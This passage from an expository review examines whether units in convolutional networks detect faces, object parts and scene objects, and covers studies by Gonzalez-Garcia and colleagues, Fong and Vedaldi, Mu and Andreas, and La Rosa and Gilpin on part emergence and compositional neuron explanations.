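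The test is also lenient. With 200 pictures per category and a significance level of 0.001, a unit can pass if a random face activates it more than a random flower in about 60% of pairs. Many units did better, and their average selectivity was close to that of face neurons recorded in monkeys. They also responded less to scrambled faces than to intact ones, so they weren't just responding to eyes or skin texture. Baek and colleagues found selective units for only 39 of the 1,000 ImageNet categories, mostly ones whose images produced similar responses.

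Two later studies found evidence against the claim about faces. Dipani and Ratan Murty found candidate units in untrained networks, including an AlexNet, when they relaxed their threshold, but the units' preferences didn't consistently hold on a new set of images. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, got the same result with an untrained ResNet-50. They also tested eight ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels. In these networks' final layer, 3.6% of units preferred faces and 3.2% preferred scenes, and both preferences held on two new image sets.

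Baek's team also tested new images, and their units still preferred faces. But the new sets they describe contain only faces, so the comparison objects apparently came from the original collection. The later studies used new faces and new objects. A unit that prefers faces because of how the original flowers and chairs were drawn or lit would pass Baek's test but fail the later ones, so the later results are more convincing. Le's untrained network is consistent with those results, since its best unit was only 2.2 points better than always answering "no face".

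Even if Baek's result held up, it would undermine only part of the 2014 claim. If someone ran the 2014 labelling task on a random AlexNet and the workers found 120 object units, most of Places-CNN's 141 would not be evidence of learning, and might reflect the architecture or the workers' readiness to name a theme. If they found 10, training would account for nearly all of the 141. In both cases, the difference between Places-CNN and ImageNet-CNN would still need an explanation, because both started from random weights. So would the dog units that turned into waterfall and cow units when the training task changed. The ablation results would also stand, since a network can rely on a unit whether training created it or only strengthened an existing preference. Baek's experiments suggest that training strengthens existing preferences. Training on ImageNet with an added face category made the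 face units more selective than they were before training, while training without that category made them less selective.

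## What the units show about learning parts without part labels

Zhou and colleagues took the object units in Places-CNN as evidence of something more general. They argued that a network which learns to name a whole also learns to detect its parts, even if nobody labels them. The sound network and the image generator developed object units without scene labels, so naming wholes isn't the only way to get such units, but the argument needs it only to be one way. It has four steps:

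1. The objects in a scene largely determine its category, and their exact positions matter less.
2. The same objects appear in many categories. A lamp can stand in a bedroom, a hotel room or an office, so detecting lamps helps with several labels at once.
3. Places-CNN has units for beds, lamps and people, although none of its labels names them.
4. Learning to name a whole therefore produces detectors for its parts, or at least for the parts that help to tell one whole from another.

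The third step could have turned out differently. Earlier programs had classified scenes by their textures, or by a coarse summary of the layout called GIST, without detecting any objects. A convolutional network could have learned something similar, and some of the 115 pool5 units that don't detect objects may respond to such features. The fourth step generalises from one kind of whole, scenes, so it needs testing on another.

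### Why photographs of objects are a harder case

The obvious test is whether a network trained only to classify objects learns to detect their parts, such as wheels and heads. Zhou and colleagues thought photographs of objects couldn't answer this, because the parts that help a network may not be ones people have words for. We divide a face into eyes, nose and mouth because each has its own function, but a network that only has to recognise faces has no reason to divide them the same way.

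The difference comes from how much the parts' positions vary relative to each other. If a lamp can stand in any of ten positions relative to a bed, a unit that responds to the edge of the bed plus a lamp in one of those positions will fit about a tenth of bedrooms, while a unit for lamps alone will fit all of them. Training therefore favours a unit that responds only to the whole lamp. In a face, the nose always sits between the eyes, so a unit for the nose and the inner corner of the left eye fits about as many faces as a unit for the nose alone, and many different ways of dividing a face into parts would work equally well.

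An object-trained network with few units for named parts, such as wheels and heads, might therefore have learned parts that have no names, or it might not have learned parts at all.

### Looking for heads, wheels and legs

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, ran this test on AlexNet. They used PASCAL-Part, a collection of photographs in which annotators had outlined the parts of each object, and kept 105 parts of 16 kinds of object. The method had five steps:

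1. They took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object labels and continued its training on detecting 20 kinds of object. This second stage gave the network a box around each object but no information about parts.
2. They cropped each photograph to one object and ran the crop through the network. Every peak in a unit's activation map counted as a guess at the location of a part, and a higher peak counted as a more confident guess.
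3. They fitted a regression for each pair of unit and part. It converts the position of a peak, and the activations around it, into a box of the right size and shape. This was necessary because the theoretical field of a conv5 unit covers most of the object, which is far too large an area for an ear.
4. They counted a guess as correct if its box had an IoU of at least 0.4 with an annotated part, and then calculated the average precision (AP).
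5. They used a genetic algorithm to find a good combination of units for each part. The algorithm starts with 200 random groups of units, recombines the ones with the highest AP, changes some members at random and repeats this for 100 generations.

They considered a part to have emerged if the best combination of conv5 units had an AP above 30%. Only 34 of the 105 parts did. Horse torsos reached 72.3% and cat heads 59.1%, but horse ears reached only 6.6% and people's feet 2.6%. A more generous rule required only that the combination find more than half of a part's instances, and 71 parts passed. So for many parts, the units find most instances but also fire on many other things, as the butterfly and airplane units did.

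The researchers designed the test to favour the network by showing it only the object, without the background, and using photographs from its own training set. They conclude that 34 is a modest number and that earlier reports, based on a few strong activations, gave too strong an impression.

Even 34 may be too high a count, because some of those parts would have passed the 30% mark even if conv5 had learned nothing about them. In conv1, where units respond to edges and colours, the best single unit has an AP of 73.0% for the body of a bottle, 48.7% for a horse's torso and 43.1% for a cow's. A unit with an 11-pixel receptive field can't recognise a torso. These scores probably come from the regression, since each crop contains one object and a torso usually fills the middle of it. Without the regression, these conv1 units have an AP of zero for the two torsos. But the regression can't explain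 the results for small parts in varying positions, such as cat heads, for which conv1 reaches only 16.8%.

The parts that emerged tend to be large. A part's average size correlates with its AP at 0.7. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also blacked out each part in the photographs and measured how far the network's score for the object fell. This measure of a part's importance correlates with AP at 0.65, which they take as confirmation that networks develop units for the parts that matter most for recognition. But importance also correlates with size at 0.87, since blacking out a large part removes more of the object. Controlling for size reduces the correlation between importance and AP from 0.65 to about 0.12, so the three correlations give little support to the claim. Better support comes from a few exceptions, such as bicycle wheels and people's heads, which cover only about a fifth of the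 object but have an AP of around 60%.

### Named parts among the units that matter

The team also asked what share of the units respond to a part at all. For each of the 256 conv5 units and each of the 16 kinds of object, an annotator saw the ten crops of that object that activated the unit most. The annotator said whether the highlighted areas showed the same thing in at least seven of the ten and, if so, named it. Unlike the workers in the 2014 study, these annotators could answer "no".

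On average, 18 units (7%) responded to a named part of a given object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to something else, mostly colours, textures, pieces of parts or several parts together. For 78% of the units, the annotators found no common theme.

The 7% is an average per object, not the share of the network's units that detect parts. A unit that detects horses' legs will usually have no theme in pictures of cars. Eighteen units for each of 16 objects makes 288 pairs of unit and object, more than the 256 units in the layer. The average is compatible with nearly every unit responding to a part of some object, or with a small group of units responding to parts of many.

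Next, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed each unit in turn, as in the ablation studies of scene networks, and measured how far the network's score for the correct object fell. They called a unit discriminative for an object if the fall was more than two standard deviations above the average. Each object had nine such units on average, which isn't surprising, since a bell curve would put about six of 256 values that far above the average. But removing the nine together lowered the average score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, while removing all the others, about 247 units, lowered it by only 28.8.

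The named parts are concentrated among these few units:

| What the unit responds to | All units | Discriminative units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A named part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, mostly pieces or groups of parts | 10% | 30% |
| No common theme | 78% | 18% |

This supports the argument from wholes to parts better than the count of 34 does, because it connects the parts to what the network uses. The 30% also fits Zhou's warning about object photographs. These units include detectors for the bottom of a bicycle wheel and for a bird's wing together with its tail, useful patterns that a list of named parts would not include.

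Part of the contrast between the columns may come from how the researchers chose the pictures. A unit that hardly responds to cars can't matter much for recognising cars, and the ten car pictures it responds to most strongly will probably have little in common. Comparing the discriminative units only with other units that respond strongly to the same object would be fairer and probably give a smaller gap than 40% against 7%.

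### The same test on networks with other training

If a network develops units for the parts of whatever it has to name, a scene-trained network should have fewer units for wheels and heads than an object-trained one. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the part test on the same AlexNet design with different training. These are the average APs of the best combinations over the 105 parts:

| Training | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
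| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object labels, then object detection | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
| Object labels only | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| Scene labels only | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Object detection only, from random weights | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |

In conv5, the scene-trained network scores 18.1%, compared with 23.2% for the network trained on object labels. Workers who labelled units in 2014 also found more part units in ImageNet-CNN than in Places-CNN. The scene network's scores hardly rise from conv3 to conv5, while the other three networks' scores do, so its later layers seem to specialise in something other than object parts.

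The size of the gap is harder to interpret. Combinations of conv1 units already reach 9.6% in the network trained for object detection, so a score well above zero doesn't require any knowledge of parts. If the other networks have a similar starting point, the scene network lacks a larger proportion of what they learned about parts than the raw scores suggest. The test photographs may also have put the scene network at a disadvantage, because each is a close-up of one object, stretched to fill the input, and looks much more like a typical ImageNet photograph than a picture of a street or a kitchen.

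The last row shows that the task alone doesn't determine the result. Detecting objects should require parts at least as much as labelling them does, yet the detection network scored no higher than the scene network. The researchers attribute this to having too few detection photographs to train AlexNet from scratch. A shortage of data can't explain the scene network's low score, because Places has more photographs than ImageNet. The one-point difference between the first two rows is too small to support a conclusion, especially since the order reverses in conv3 and conv4.

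### One unit per part, or several

The 2014 study named units one at a time, as if each unit were a detector in its own right. The part test allows a comparison, because the researchers recorded both the best single unit and the best combination. These are the results for some parts in conv5:

| Part | Best single unit | Best combination | Units in the combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person's head | 58.2% | 58.2% | 1 |
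| Horse's leg | 23.4% | 33.0% | 14 |
| Cow's head | 24.6% | 41.7% | 34 |
| Aeroplane's body | 29.3% | 46.3% | 49 |
| Average over 105 parts | 19.0% | 24.2% | 18.8 |

For a person's head, the search found no combination of units that did better than a single unit. The horse's leg, cow's head and aeroplane's body reach the 30% mark only when units are combined, so a study of single units would have missed them.

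Using more units doesn't always help. Using all 256 gives an average AP of only 9.2%, because irrelevant units add false alarms. Choosing the same number of units as the genetic algorithm, but by highest individual score, gives 18.8%, slightly worse than the best single unit. The top units for a part often respond to the same version of it. The genetic algorithm picked units that complement each other, for example by responding to wheels of different sizes.

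The gain from 19.0% to 24.2% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers reported the same score, on the same photographs, that the search had optimised. Luck can also inflate the score of the best single unit, but there are only 256 single units to choose from, compared with about 10<sup>77</sup> possible combinations.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, avoided this problem by choosing units on one set of photographs and testing them on another. They recorded where each conv5 unit of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet was strongly active, then learned a weight for each unit so that the weighted sum marked out a given concept. For every type of concept, the weighted sum worked better on average than the best single unit. Performance peaked at about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Combinations should work better, they argue, because a layer has far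 fewer units than there are concepts a network may need.

The gains in both studies show that a single unit is usually an incomplete detector. Several units can represent a part by detecting different versions of it, like the six lamp units in Places-CNN, or by each providing a little evidence while detecting nothing reliably alone. The genetic algorithm suits the first case, because it counts a cow's head as found if any one of its units detects it. Only the weighted sum can also capture the second case, but its results don't distinguish the two. Fong and Vedaldi's score for marking out a concept also uses only photographs that contain the concept, so it doesn't penalise units for firing elsewhere.

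Whether a network detects lamps with one unit or ten matters little to the argument that it can learn parts from labels for wholes, but it matters more for the 2014 method, which has to name each unit on its own.

### A list of parts and their arrangement

A network can recognize the parts of something without representing how they fit together. A face with the mouth above the eyes, for example, has the same parts as a normal face. A network represents the composition if its answer depends on where the parts are relative to one another as well as on which parts are present.

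Almost all the evidence so far concerns which parts are present rather than how they are arranged. The named units, the part detectors and the damage from removing a bed from an image or a bed unit from the network are all evidence of this kind. That is enough for Zhou's argument, which relies on objects having no fixed arrangement in a scene. But for the same reason, success with scenes is little evidence about wholes whose parts must be arranged in a particular way.

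Agrawal and colleagues tested directly how much arrangement matters in an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. After pooling, each unit in the last convolutional layer gives a 6 × 6 grid of responses. They kept only the largest value in each grid, which removes all information about where in the photograph the unit responded. Image classification performance dropped only slightly, although location was critical for detecting objects and drawing boxes around them. Reducing each response to on or off also barely hurt performance. A list of which patterns are present is therefore nearly enough to classify a photograph.

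But some information about arrangement survives when a unit's position in the grid is discarded, because each unit covers a sizeable patch of the image. A unit might respond to a pillow only when there is a blanket below it, for example. Position also has some value for scenes, since the system that Qiu's team trained to pick out essential objects did worse without the objects' coordinates. A more direct test would move the objects around within a photograph without changing them, and check whether the network's answer changes.

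### Descriptions longer than one word

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a unit that responds to car wheels, cow legs and cat paws. No single part name fits it. It may respond to whatever part an object stands on, or to three unrelated parts that the network happens to represent similarly.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe such units with logical formulas. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained on 365 scene categories. Their program builds formulas from 1,105 annotated concepts using "and", "or" and "not", and looks for the one whose regions have the highest IoU with the unit's strongest 0.5% of activations. There are too many formulas to test them all, so the program uses beam search, which keeps the ten best at each length and extends only those.

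A small example shows what one-word labels can miss. Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, of which 400 show lamps, 300 show candles and 300 show other things. In the whole collection, lamps cover 2,000 pixels and candles 1,000:

| Description | Shared pixels | Combined pixels | IoU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp | 400 | 2,600 | 0.15 |
| Candle | 300 | 1,700 | 0.18 |
| Lamp or candle | 700 | 3,300 | 0.21 |

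The best single word for the unit is "candle", although the unit is active on more lamp pixels than candle pixels. The formula describes the unit better than either word.

One unit's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. With up to ten concepts, its description became a list of sports fields, including tennis courts and baseball fields but excluding football fields, and the IoU rose to 0.17. Across all the units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. An error like "bullring" is more of a problem for automatic labels than for the 2014 names, because a person looking at 60 pictures of such places could have written "sports field".

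Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 88 responded to a meaningful combination of concepts, while the other 40 (31%) responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had a common visual theme but unrelated words, and 10 responded to a narrower version of a concept, such as water that isn't blue. If Places-CNN is similar, a name like "lamp" could be accurate for some units, too narrow for others, and describe only some of the things that perhaps a third respond to. That proportion comes from a different network and depends on the researchers' own judgement of which concepts are related.

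Researchers can also use the extra words to predict mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes to the answer "swimming hole", and when the researchers coloured the water blue in a photograph of a swimming hole, several networks changed their answer to "grotto". Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network answered "clean room", although three other networks didn't make this mistake. These chosen examples don't show how often a formula predicts an error, but the label "water" alone would not have suggested changing the water's colour.

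However, some increase in IoU is to be expected with longer formulas, because the best formula of up to ten concepts can't score lower than the best single concept on the images used to choose the formula. With 1,105 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three concepts, and some will fit a unit by accident. The number of possible formulas also affects another result. With one-word labels, each concept described 2.6 units on average, but with three concepts 97% of the formulas were unique. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence that units are more specialised than one-word labels suggest. That may be right, but with so many formulas available, even two nearly identical units would often get different ones.

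The program also does not always return the best formula. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) developed a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU, and compared it with beam search on three networks. Beam search returned a different formula for 9% of the units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. Where the formulas differed, the new search raised the IoU only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18. Some pairs had the same IoU but different meanings. In one, beam search gave "ball pit or flower, but not in a dining room", while the new search gave "flower but not in a dining room, or ball pit". The photographs contained no ball pits in dining rooms, so they could not show which formula was right.

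The word "compositional" in these titles refers to logical combinations, not spatial arrangement. Mu and Andreas's formulas apply to one pixel at a time, so "lamp and bed" would mean a pixel that belongs to both, not a lamp beside a bed. They left relations such as "above" and "below" for future work, and La Rosa and Gilpin cite a 2022 method by Harth that adds relative position. A formula with "or" can show that a unit responds to several kinds of thing, but even an accurate one wouldn't show that the network represents how the parts of a scene fit together.

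### Below the strongest activations

Both the names of 2014 and these formulas describe a unit only at its strongest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and found a separate formula for each. The results for ResNet-18 were:

| Activation range | Average IoU | Units with a default label |
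| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The team found that the program gives default labels, such as "black or blue or grey", to every activation range in an untrained network, so these labels indicate that the program has found nothing specific. The weakest activations have the highest IoU and the least meaningful labels, because large regions overlap by chance. If a unit's weak activations cover 40% of all pixels and a label covers an unrelated 50%, their IoU is about 0.29.

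In the middle activation ranges, the labels are specific but often differ from the labels for the strongest activations. One unit responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units across all five ranges and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated things, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the strongest activations. They warn that this judgement is subjective. The figure would also be too high if they counted default labels as unrelated to the others. Still, a unit that looks like a lamp detector on its top 60 images may respond to something very different at half that strength, and the later layers receive those weaker responses too.

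Like the labels from Network Dissection, all these descriptions are limited to annotated concepts. One of Mu and Andreas's units has the formula "cradle or bus or fire escape", but it seems to respond to vertical rails, for which the collection has no label. As Zhou pointed out with faces, a useful pattern needn't be one that people have thought to name. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replace the human outlines with those of a segmentation model that can look for any concept a user types in. This method could find the rails, but only if a user typed in "vertical rails". For the strongest activations of a scene-trained ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.079, compared with 0.070 using human outlines, although each figure uses its own set of outlines.
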